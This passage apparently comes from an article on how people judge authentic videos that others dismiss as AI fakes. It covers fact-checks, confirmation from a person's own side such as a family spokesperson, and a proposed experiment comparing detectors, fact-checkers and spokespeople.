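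Fact-checks can also work, as one did against a false denial in experiments by Schiff and colleagues. Partisans may find a verdict even harder to reject when it comes from their own side. Pretti's family had good reason to wish the January clip was fake, but their spokesperson confirmed that he was the man in it. People could easily have called an opponent's confirmation a lie. Confirmation from the same side doesn't always work, though. Trump said the video of the White House window was probably AI, although his own staff had accepted it as genuine. Researchers could test the idea by showing people a damaging clip of a politician they support and varying whether a detector, a fact-checker or the politician's own spokesperson confirms it.
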